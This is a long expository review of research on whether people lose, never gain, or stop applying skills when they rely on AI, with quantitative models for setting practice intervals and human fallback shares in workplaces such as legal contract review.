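People may also perform poorly without AI because they never learned the skill in the first place, which is called never-skilling. Researchers can test for this by comparing them with people who learned the same thing without AI, preferably some time after the lesson.

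Most studies cannot separate these causes, because impatience and ignorance can both lower scores on a test given minutes after the tool disappears. The comparison group matters too. Trattner points out that people who used AI can score lower than people who practised by hand even if they are no worse than when they started, because both groups may have improved. He also describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people judged new claims less accurately each week, straight after using AI. Nobody did the same exercise without AI, so boredom could have caused the decline.

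### Learning with a chatbot

In the best-known experiment on never-skilling, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and some without AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent, but its users then scored 17 percent lower than the comparison group in an exam without AI. At that rate, a student who would have scored 60 after practising without AI would score about 50 after practising with the chatbot.

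*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found that the students did not recognise this decline. An employer who asks staff whether AI has weakened their skills may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

Bastani's team also gave some students a tutor version that offered hints but not solutions. Their practice grades also improved, and they did little or no worse on the exam. The same model could therefore do harm or not, depending on whether it left students something to work out. The experiment covered one subject in one school system, and it does not show how long the exam deficit lasted.

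Working programmers can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn a Python library, a package of ready-made code, with or without an AI chat assistant. Immediately after the 35-minute task, the developers took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 50 percent on average, against 67 percent for the others. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that developers who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more in any case. Since the library was new to them, they had no knowledge of it to lose, but the result suggests that experienced employees can keep their existing skills and still fail to learn new ones when their work changes.

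There is less evidence over longer periods. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that uses 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose, but their scores on closed-book exams and entrance exams fell. The researchers compared students who adopted AI at different times rather than assigning anyone to use it, so their estimates are valid only if the scores of early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends.

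Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, some with ordinary generative AI. Riva and colleagues report that the AI users scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, enough to lift an average student above about 60 percent of the comparison group. The gain was still there a week later, and it was larger among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts than among those who had it write for them. Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested 194 physics undergraduates, who learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a class designed around active participation.

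In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people practised writing cover letters. Those who practised with an AI tool did better in a test a day later than those who practised alone. In a follow-up experiment, people who could see an AI-written letter but not edit it improved just as much, so they seem to have learned from a good example.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because people gained when they could study the AI's output and lost when it replaced their own attempt. A student who copies a solution skips the step that the exam will test, while a cover-letter writer who sees a strong letter knows what to aim for when she next writes her own. This pattern is not proven, because people in most of these experiments chose how to use the tool, but it also appears in the evidence from workplaces.

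### Giving up sooner

Impatience is easiest to see in short experiments that let people skip questions. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading. In the first, 354 American adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones as easy as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

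Part of that gap arose because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak solvers with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. The researchers recognised the problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people, screening them with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with former AI users solving 71 percent and the others 77 percent. Former AI users skipped 10 percent of problems and the others 7 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

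Results within the AI group varied with how people had used the AI. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. These groups had done about equally well on the opening test, so the answer-seekers were not simply worse at fractions. They may have been less interested, which would explain both the copying and the skipping.

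Deskilling is an unlikely explanation, since adults don't lose a school skill in 15 minutes. Lost motivation could explain the skipping. But the people who worked alone had also just practised a dozen problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while those who asked the AI for answers had practised hardly any. The experiments can't separate the effects of motivation and practice, though a second test the next day might have.

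Maier and colleagues used a similar task to test whether changing the interface would help. They had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic and then take a test without AI. Most of them had an assistant that gave general guidance unless they explicitly asked for an answer. Between problems, some of these people saw a message about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning, with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood the method. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the whole solution.

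The message about people's own AI use roughly halved their odds of asking for complete answers and raised their odds of solving a test problem by half. Someone who would otherwise solve 60 percent of the problems would solve about 69 percent. The researchers found no evidence that the points changed anything. An employer could add such a message without restricting AI use, which helps because people can get around restrictions, and Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers discourages weaker learners. Nobody has yet shown that the message still works after people have seen it many times.

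### Gains that outlasted the tool

In a larger experiment on work-like tasks, people did no worse once the AI was gone. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. Each read an email from a fictional boss, analysed several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone explained the root cause of the problem and answered questions about the material without AI.

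With AI, people with less education scored 1.24 standard deviations higher on the main task, and people with more education scored 0.83 higher. Most of that gain disappeared when the AI was taken away. But on the unaided questions, less educated people who had used AI still scored 0.17 standard deviations above similar people who had not. More educated people showed a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. Among AI users, those who took a great deal of help wrote good replies whether or not they tried hard, but they did well on the unaided questions only if they had also put in effort.

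Money may be one reason the results differ from those of the fraction experiments. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers. In Argentina, people could earn up to 25,000 pesos in supermarket vouchers, more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage, and their unaided answers counted toward the reward. This gave them a reason to read what the AI told them about the problem. The unaided questions were also about the same case, so they measured whether people had understood it. Cruces and colleagues do not treat them as a general test of skill.

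The same caution applies to an experiment with 91 law students at the University of Minnesota (the count is from La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*). About half used AI to synthesise a set of legal materials, and then all of them applied those materials to a client's problem without AI. The researchers had expected the AI users to do worse on this second task, but they did better. In National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, the team attributes this to the AI users building on a better first document. That helps during an outage, when staff still have the AI's earlier work, but it would not help them with a new client.

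All the students then used AI to revise their memos. This improved the weak memos but often made the strong ones worse. Lawyers who can already do the work well may therefore have the most reason to be careful about letting AI rewrite it.

### Experienced professionals

The strongest evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations that doctors at several centres performed without AI, 795 before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths and 648 after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. All the doctors were experienced before the AI arrived and had months of experience with it by the later examinations, so the drop could reflect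 a true loss of skill.

Margondai and colleagues set out other doctors' published objections to the study. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which also affects the result. Only 19 doctors took part, and because each performed many examinations, a bad spell for one or two could shift the average. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This last objection is not decisive, since advanced growths are usually larger and easier to see.

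The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI. If something else changed at those centres, such as the workload, the effect would look like deskilling. An earlier randomised trial found that the same kind of software did not help doctors detect more adenomas, so it is not obvious that they would have come to depend on it.

Even if the fall in detection is real, its cause could be a lost habit of searching. A doctor used to seeing a box around every suspicious spot may scan the picture less actively without one, although he could still recognise an adenoma if he looked at it directly. A reminder and a few supervised examinations might restore the habit, but a doctor who had lost the ability to recognise adenomas would need retraining. Budzyń's figures are consistent with both explanations.

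In a randomised experiment, David Autor of MIT and six Google researchers gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an AI drafting assistant for three months, according to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI. The assistant improved drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety. At the end, all the lawyers reviewed a patent application without AI. Among those with at least seven years' experience, lawyers who had used the assistant did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain.

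The juniors' average hides differences among them. Yao reports that their unaided reviews were more often either poor or good than those of juniors without AI. Autor's team takes this to mean that the tool sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A firm that checked only the average would see no effect and could miss the trainees who were falling behind.

This experiment is the closest match to a law firm's situation, because the participants were practising lawyers who used the tool in their ordinary work. However, only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished it, and Google, which funded it, is a client of the participating firms. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), shows that lawyers with the assistant also received training in using AI for patent drafting, so some of the seniors' gain may come from the training. Three months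 is also short compared with the seven or more years over which those seniors had built up their skill. They may have been relying on that earlier skill, as the operators in Bainbridge's automated plants did.

The last task was also a review of someone else's draft, so it tested the ability to check a patent more than the ability to write one alone. A firm that needed its lawyers to draft without AI during an outage would learn little from it.

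### Outages, a ban and four days without

Unplanned outages show how people perform when they lose a tool during real work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced resolved about 30 percent more. The most skilled gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced.

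So these agents had learned something. The firm had trained the assistant on text from its best performers, and agents saw its suggestions all day on problems that kept recurring. The staged introduction helps rule out the explanation that agents get faster with time, since those still waiting for the assistant were gaining experience too. Agents kept their speed during the outages, but the outages are weaker evidence on whether their answers were as good. Customer support is also a favourable case for learning, because an agent soon finds out whether an answer worked, unlike a lawyer approving a clause.

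Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared the activity of 88,022 software developers in Italy, France and Portugal on GitHub, a site for sharing code. During the ban, Italian developers' output of code and new projects fell by 6.4 percent relative to that of developers in the other two countries. They also started using new programming languages 8.4 percent less, which the paper treats as a fall in skill acquisition. But by this measure, a developer who had ChatGPT write a program in an unfamiliar language would count as having acquired the language even if she couldn't read the program.

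An earlier study of the same ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared only the four days before it with the four days after and found no significant change in the overall quantity or quality of work. Bonabi and colleagues report that the study found less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT, while Cruces and colleagues report that it found the gap widened in favour of experienced developers. These accounts contradict each other, so the result by experience is best set aside.

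The ban provides little evidence about lasting effects on skill. The 6.4 percent drop in output came from losing the tool. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months, so developers had had little time to forget how they used to work. Its use in programming was also modest then. A four-week ban would probably reduce output far more at the software company where AI later wrote about 90 percent of the changes.

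In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users of language models in South Korea agreed to avoid them for four consecutive working days and to write a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. They were six university students, a junior developer, an English tutor, a DJ and a content creator. The researchers did not measure the quality of the participants' work, so the diaries cannot show how much worse it became, if at all.

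They do illustrate all three causes. One student, who usually had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor, decided that imperfect English would do, which was a change in her standards rather than her ability. Another said she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and doubted she could, which is never-skilling. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding it. It is hard to tell whether he had lost the skill or never had it.

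The diaries also record practical problems that experiments miss. Participants underestimated how long tasks would take, and some put work off until the four days were over. They found search engines laborious and felt awkward asking colleagues for help, though some who asked found people more useful than the AI. But they also reported understanding their work better, because they had to build the reasoning themselves. A manager planning for an outage could expect similar delays even from staff whose skills are intact.

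### Calculators, chess and programming contests

Evidence from older tools is the main reason to doubt that AI will erode skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pooled 79 and 54 classroom studies of calculators. Pupils who used calculators became better at arithmetic operations and problem solving. Parents and teachers had worried about calculators much as people now worry about chatbots.

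The comparison between calculators and chatbots has limits. A pupil with a calculator still has to choose the calculation, whereas a chatbot can read the question, choose the method and write the explanation. Margondai and colleagues think this difference might matter, but they call it a hypothesis with weak early support. The calculator studies also took place in classrooms, where a teacher decides when pupils can use calculators. Bastani's hint-giving tutor similarly limited the help students got, but nobody set such limits for students with the unrestricted chatbot.

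Chess is a closer parallel, since computers play it far better than any human. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) in which players who trained with chess computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year, with the gains mostly among lower-rated players. The computer acts as the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves. They also train knowing that they will have to play without its help, because tournament rules forbid using a computer during a game.

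Yao looked for the same effect among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick fixes. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6 percent of the average gain. He found no significant link among users who had also qualified for elite contests, which are held in person and forbid AI.

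Among the newer generation of users who reached the finals of the largest university contest, the association was reversed. Teams whose members had shifted more towards the AI-like pattern scored somewhat higher without AI, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise harder and screen out those who rely on it instead of practising. If he is right, a future test without AI may matter even to people who practise with AI every day, much as a proficiency check does for a pilot.

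His evidence is indirect. Good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, and the shift towards the pattern did not closely match the timing of any AI tool's release. The qualifiers were also exceptionally able and ambitious, so an ordinary company could not expect its staff to behave as they do.

### The results side by side

The table leaves out the calculator and chess studies, which did not test the loss of a generative or diagnostic AI. "None" in the third column means the test followed immediately.

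| People and task | Time with AI | Time since withdrawal | Performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students, mathematics | Practice before an exam | Until the exam | 17 percent worse than classmates; little or no loss with a hint-only tutor |
| Chinese secondary students, schoolwork | Up to 30 months | Closed-book exams | Lower exam scores |
| Developers, new code library | 35 minutes | None | 50 percent on a quiz, against 67 |
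| American adults, fractions (second experiment) | About 10 minutes | None | 71 percent solved, against 77 |
| Adults, fractions with feedback on their AI use | One session | None | Higher odds of a correct answer than without the feedback |
| Argentine adults, business problem | About 20 minutes | None | Slightly better among the less educated; no clear change among the more educated |
| Undergraduates, unfamiliar topic | One session | None, and one week | 0.27 standard deviations better |
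| Law students, client problem | One task | None | Better, working from better notes |
| Doctors, colonoscopy | Months | Examinations without AI, after AI became routine | Adenomas found in 22.4 percent, down from 28.4; contested |
| Patent lawyers, reviewing an application | Three months | Final task without AI | Better with seven or more years' experience; no average change for juniors |
| Call-centre agents, customer chats | Months | During outages | Still faster than before AI |
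| Italian developers, open-source code | Up to about four months | Four weeks | Output 6.4 percent lower, including the loss of the tool |
| Finalists in a programming contest | Years of practice, AI use inferred | AI-free contest | Slightly higher scores with more AI-like practice |

Most of the controlled experiments lasted less than an hour, and their participants were mostly students or people recruited online. Few studies have followed experienced professionals for months, and of those, Budzyń's had no comparison group and Autor's lost nearly a third of its lawyers. No study has yet measured how professionals perform before they adopt AI, followed them for several years alongside colleagues who don't adopt it, and then tested both groups without AI, first on the day the tool is removed and again after a week or two of working without it. The second test would show how much of a drop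 comes from lost habits that return on their own and how much from lost skills that have to be retaught.

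## How much practice is enough, and how often

A legal team that wants some lawyers to stay able to review contracts without AI has to decide how many contracts each should review by hand, and how often. Nobody seems to have measured how much practice is enough for this kind of work. The nearest evidence is research on how quickly people lose a trained skill once they stop using it. Several mathematical models from 2026 also calculate how much practice would make up for the loss.

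### Which skills fade fastest

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without use, their average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. The average person would then do worse than about 92 percent of people who had just finished training.

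Physical tasks and tasks that reward speed held up better than mental tasks and tasks that reward accuracy. Similarly, Casner's airline pilots could still handle the aircraft but lost track of where they were. Contract review is a mental task that rewards accuracy, so skill at it probably fades faster.

Later work complicates this. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another pooled analysis, also found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice and the more mental effort the task took. But it found only modest loss on complex tasks, and contract review is both complex and mentally demanding. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is much larger, with 1,344 results from 457 reports, and it treats time since last use as a continuous scale. Anyone setting a practice interval needs this, because they have to compare the loss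 at different points, such as three months and a year. However, it covers only skills that involve movement, so it gives no figure for reading contracts.

These studies also measured people who had stopped doing a task altogether. A lawyer who checks an AI's list of risks every day still reads clauses and thinks about them, so she may lose her skill more slowly. She may also have years of experience, while many people in such studies had only recently learned the task.

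Official retraining intervals can be much longer than the time it takes for skills to decline. An American Heart Association resuscitation certificate lasts two years, but people's chest compressions usually get worse within months of a course. Some hospitals therefore have staff practise briefly every three months.

### Putting a number on the ability to check

To decide how often to practice, a team needs to know how much skill is enough. Gan and Gan propose calculating this for verification capacity using signal detection theory, a standard method of scoring how well people tell two kinds of case apart.

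Suppose a lawyer reviews 100 contracts that contain a known error and 100 that do not. Her hit rate is the share of faulty contracts she flags. Her false-alarm rate is the share of sound contracts she flags by mistake. The team needs both figures, because a lawyer who flagged every contract would catch every error. The two combine into a sensitivity score called d' ("d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

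The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. A lawyer who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound contracts has a d' of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. A lawyer who flags contracts at random has a d' of 0, because she flags flawed and sound contracts at the same rate.

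Gan and Gan then square the score, because squared scores from independent sources of evidence can be added together. They subtract a baseline, the squared score of people without the relevant training, which they set at 0.25 in their example, and call the remainder capability. This lawyer's capability is 1.645² − 0.25 = 2.46.

We can use the same steps to calculate the capability a reviewer needs to meet a target. To catch 90 percent of errors with 5 percent false alarms, a reviewer needs a d' of 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.926, and therefore a capability of 8.31. That is 3.4 times the capability of the lawyer who catches half the errors.

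A team can reduce the requirement by tolerating more false alarms during an outage. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, catching 90 percent of errors takes a capability of 4.26, about half as much. The team would have more work, though. If it reviews 200 contracts a month by hand and most are sound, it would wrongly flag about 40 instead of 10, and someone would have to check each one again. A team could agree on the higher rate in advance as part of its degraded mode.

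Pilots meet their minimum practice requirement by completing a set number of landings, and reactor operators by working a set number of shifts. Gan and Gan would instead base the minimum on the share of errors that people must be able to catch.

### Covering the wait for new training

A team that meets its requirement on the day the AI fails may fall below it before new training helps. Gan and Gan write q for the share of capability that survives each period, and L for the number of periods before newly started training counts. If no earlier training takes effect in the meantime, the team must start with at least q^−(L−1) times the required capability to avoid falling short.

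With their illustrative values, 90 percent of capability survives each period and training takes four periods to take effect. To meet the target of 90 percent detection at 5 percent false alarms, the team must start with a capability of 8.31 ÷ 0.9³ = 11.4, enough to catch about 96 percent of errors. Detection then falls to 94, 92 and finally 90 percent, just as the first newly trained people become useful. A team that started at 8.31 would catch only about 81 percent by the fourth period.

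The formula also gives an interval between refreshers. A lawyer trained to 11.4 who then stops practising will fall to 8.31 after three periods, so she needs a refresher by then. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of loss, with each period lasting a month.

| Capability surviving each month | Months until detection falls from 96 to 90 percent |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1.4 |
| 90 percent | 3 |
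| 95 percent | 6 |
| 98 percent | 16 |

Rates of skill loss that would all look plausible to a manager give practice intervals ranging from six weeks to well over a year. Guessing the rate is therefore almost as bad as guessing the interval.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that people keep losing skill during the outage, because lawyers who spend it reviewing contracts by hand are practising. Gan and Gan note that the requirement falls if this work keeps their skill up, if scheduled training is about to take effect, or if the outage ends sooner.

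Storing up skill in advance also has limits. If training needed 12 periods to take effect, the starting capability would have to be 26.5, which means catching more than 99.9 percent of errors. No reviewer is likely to manage that. When a skill takes a long time to teach, the team has to keep practising it, bring in outside help or accept a lower target.

### Why a better AI can leave a weaker reserve

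Gan and Gan also simulated how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. They compared three organisations that differ only in how good their automated checker is. Each decides how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much separate training to pay for, to minimise the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. Each also bears the full harm of its errors, so none neglects skill because others would bear that harm. From one period to the next, 85 percent of capability survives, and new training takes effect in the next period. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in outages that average about eight periods.

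The table gives the results after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100 percent | 86.8 percent | 75.0 percent | 77.8 percent |
| Middle | 31 percent | 91.1 percent | 50.0 percent | 74.6 percent |
| Strongest | None | 99.3 percent | 21.5 percent | 71.5 percent |

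The organisation with the strongest checker catches nearly all errors while the checker works, but about a fifth after it fails. People with no special training would catch 12.6 percent.

Extra human skill adds less when the checker is already good. By Gan and Gan's formula, giving an untrained person one more unit of capability raises detection from 13 to 30 percent with no checker, from 47 to 59 percent with the weakest checker, and from 99.1 to 99.4 percent with the strongest. An organisation whose checker works most of the time gets little for its training budget on an ordinary day, so it spends less on training.

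This effect does not occur in every setting. Where an organisation tolerates very few false alarms (less than about 2.3 percent) and catches fewer than half its errors, a better checker can make human skill more valuable. Some tools may also help experts more than novices.

### When keeping no practice makes sense

In this simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker keeps no routine practice, which is the best choice under its own objective, even with outages counted. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, against 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. When all three organisations start with the same skill, the combined cost per period is 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the strongest. If the organisation with the strongest checker practised enough to match the reserve of the one with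 the weakest, it would add to its costs every day for a benefit it rarely uses.

The case for less practice is stronger when the work can wait. A legal team that can postpone its contracts until the tool returns has little need for lawyers who can review them unaided. The same is true of a team that can hire outside reviewers in time, or that has a second AI tool good enough to meet the target alone. In Gan and Gan's formula, evidence from another source reduces the human requirement, sometimes to zero. But the second tool must make different mistakes from the first, unlike the models that agreed on the wrong price for the bottles.

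For the same total downtime, frequent brief outages give an organisation less reason to keep up its skills than rare long ones. With the middle checker, if outages occur at random in a fifth of all periods, the organisation invests nothing in skill when it bears less than about 6 percent of the harm from errors. If the same downtime comes in long spells, that threshold falls to about 3 percent, because skill built in one bad period is likely to be useful in the next.

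Several assumptions in the simulation favour keeping no practice. The most important is that training takes effect in the next period, which is why the organisation with the strongest checker raises its detection rate from 21.5 to 62.6 percent within five periods. Retraining could take much longer if all its experienced reviewers have left. Gan and Gan also assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. But a software update that disables the checker may also introduce errors, and a dishonest supplier might wait for an outage to send an altered contract.

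Managers who do not bear all the harm will also maintain too little skill. In the simulation, an organisation with the middle checker that bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors at the start of an outage, instead of 50 percent. A hospital or an audit firm could easily be in this position, because patients and investors suffer much of the harm.

One compromise is to require every organisation to always be able to catch at least half of errors without its checker. This raises the cost for the organisation with the strongest checker by 0.106 per period, or 15 percent. Its total of 0.807 is still less than half the cost for the organisation with the weakest checker. The other two organisations already keep enough skill to meet the minimum, so their costs don't change.

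The choice between minimising expected cost and setting a minimum standard depends mostly on whether gains elsewhere can make up for an error. A company that loses money on a bad contract clause can offset the loss with savings on thousands of other contracts, so minimising expected cost is a sensible aim. Better detection on other days doesn't help a patient whose cancer a doctor missed during an outage. For work of that kind, a minimum standard that applies even on the worst day is easier to defend. It also doesn't require an estimate of how often outages will happen, which organisations can seldom get from their own records.

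### The share of cases people should handle

Another approach asks how much of the daily work people must keep doing for their skill to hold steady. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that chooses how much of a task to route through a worker instead of leaving it to the AI. Call that share h, and call the AI's failure rate π. The worker forgets at a rate γ on the work left to the AI. She learns at a rate φ on the work she is involved in, but only in proportion to how often the AI fails. Her skill stays level when the two balance:

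φπh = γ(1 − h), which gives h = γ/(φπ + γ)

A more reliable AI makes π smaller and the required share larger, because the worker gets fewer failures to learn from and forgets just as fast.

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, a paper on liability contracts, credits Singh and colleagues for the formula and applies it to five occupations.

| Occupation | Assumed AI failure rate | Minimum share of cases for people |
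|---|---|---|
| Software development | 30 percent | 75 percent |
| Legal research | 25 percent | 76 percent |
| Radiology | 10 percent | 92 percent |
| Audit | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Social work | 35 percent | 81 percent |

On these figures, a radiology department would have to read more than nine scans in ten without relying on AI, which would leave little reason to buy it. But Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, set the rates of learning and forgetting by judgment from published evidence, including the contested colonoscopy study. Raising or lowering the forgetting rate by half leaves the share of scans read without relying on AI between 85 and 94 percent, so his choice of that rate is not the main weakness.

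The formula's main weakness is its assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. Under the formula, a junior lawyer who works carefully through a contract that the AI would have handled correctly learns nothing from it and only avoids forgetting. But lawyers learned to read contracts for generations before AI existed. Some of the experiments on AI withdrawal also contradict the assumption. People who only looked at a letter written by AI wrote better letters the next day, and call-centre agents who had worked with an AI assistant were still faster during outages than they had been before using it.

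Bauer tests what happens without this assumption. If checking a correct AI answer teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the share falls from 92 to 67 percent for radiology and, by the same formula, from 76 to 55 percent for legal research. If checking teaches just as much, the shares drop to 53 and 44 percent, and the AI's reliability no longer affects them. They are still large because Bauer's forgetting rates are close to his learning rates.

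He thinks the original assumption is closer to the truth. In an experiment he cites, inexperienced readers' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That shows how easily a bad suggestion misleads people, but not that they learn nothing from checking good ones.

In their main model, Singh and colleagues assume that people learn best from an AI that usually works and sometimes fails, so a firm competing for workers may involve them most when the AI's reliability is intermediate. That pattern weakens or disappears if people are assumed to learn only from failures or only from working alongside an AI that functions.

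Whether holding skill steady is worthwhile also depends on how reliable the AI is expected to be. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers cannot leave involves them less as it expects the AI to become more reliable, because it will need them less often. Such a firm could reasonably let its workers' skill decline even if it knows how much work would preserve it.

### One AI-free day in five

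A weekly day without AI would be easier to organise than a quota of cases. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulated it with 100 workers over 200 steps. Their model tracks capability H, from 0 to 1, and the share of work D that a person delegates to AI. Capability changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part, learning, grows with the work a person still does, (1 − D), and with the skill she already has, so a person with almost no skill relearns very slowly. The small constant ε keeps relearning from stopping. The second part, forgetting, grows with the share of work she delegates. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating.

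With an AI rated at 0.9 on the same scale, the simulated workers' average capability settled at 0.159. That baseline already included some practice, because the AI failed 5 percent of the time. One AI-free day in five raised capability to 0.305. That is 92 percent higher, as Park and colleagues report, but still well below the 0.5 they treat as the threshold for resilience. Capability passed that threshold only with two AI-free days in five, when it reached 0.528.

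These numbers are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate in each field to a single observed decline, and several of those declines have other possible explanations. For example, they treated the fall in detection in the colonoscopy study as a loss of capability. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the model's main prediction, a sudden collapse of skill once AI passes a certain quality. The simulation also assumes that the share of work delegated to AI rises by itself, whereas an employer can decide how much its staff delegate.

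The legal team from the earlier example illustrates how these rules differ in practice. Its five lawyers together have 600 hours a month, and reviewing a contract takes three hours by hand or 45 minutes with AI.

| Rule | Contracts reviewed by hand | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| AI every day | 0 | 800 |
| One AI-free day in five | 40 | 680 |
| Two AI-free days in five | 80 | 560 |
| Bauer's 76 percent of cases | 185 | 245 |
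| No AI | 200 | 200 |

Working one day in five without AI reduces the team's output by 15 percent. Reviewing 76 percent of contracts by hand, Bauer's share, reduces it by 69 percent. Much of the gap arises because one day in five is a share of time and Bauer's figure is a share of contracts. Hand review is slow, so a fifth of the team's time covers only 6 percent of its contracts, and Bauer's share would take up 93 percent of its time. Before adopting any such rule, a manager should ask whether the figure is a share of hours or of cases.

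None of the three models shows how to space the practice. One AI-free day a week and ten AI-free weeks a year take about the same time, but the second plan leaves most of the year without practice. If capability falls by 10 percent a month, someone who goes nine months without practice loses about 60 percent of it. Short, frequent sessions are therefore safer when skill fades quickly.

### Whom to keep in practice

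The team could also concentrate practice on some of its lawyers. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm that needs skill only as a fallback gives the most practice to its least skilled workers. Each hour of practice adds more to their skill because they have the most to learn, and the firm pays them less once they have learned. The firm sets a target skill level, brings weaker workers up to it where possible, and gives no practice to workers who would stay above it without practice.

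The answer can change when workers are free to leave. If pay is standardised, firms compete partly by offering jobs that build skills, and these jobs appeal most to skilled workers whose ability is already near the AI's. A firm may then give these workers the most practice. It may also invest less in skills overall, because employees can take their skills to a competitor. In one example with two identical firms, one trains its workers, while the other hires from the same pool, trains no one and makes slightly more money.

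Firms should be cautious about leaving skilled workers without practice. In the study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted precision better than total experience did, which suggests that even experienced people lose skill when they stop practising. Singh and colleagues assume instead that people who are at least as good as the AI lose nothing when they stop, and that people just below its level lose very little.

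The model's result that the least skilled workers should get practice fits the patent experiment better, because the AI tool seems to have replaced learning for some of the junior lawyers.

### The data that would set a real interval

All the figures from these models depend on rates that nobody has measured for AI-dependent work. To use Gan and Gan's method, a team needs a detection target, which it chooses; the time a new person takes to become competent, which it can get from training records; and the rate at which capability fades. It can get that last rate only by testing the same people repeatedly without AI and recording how much they practise between tests.

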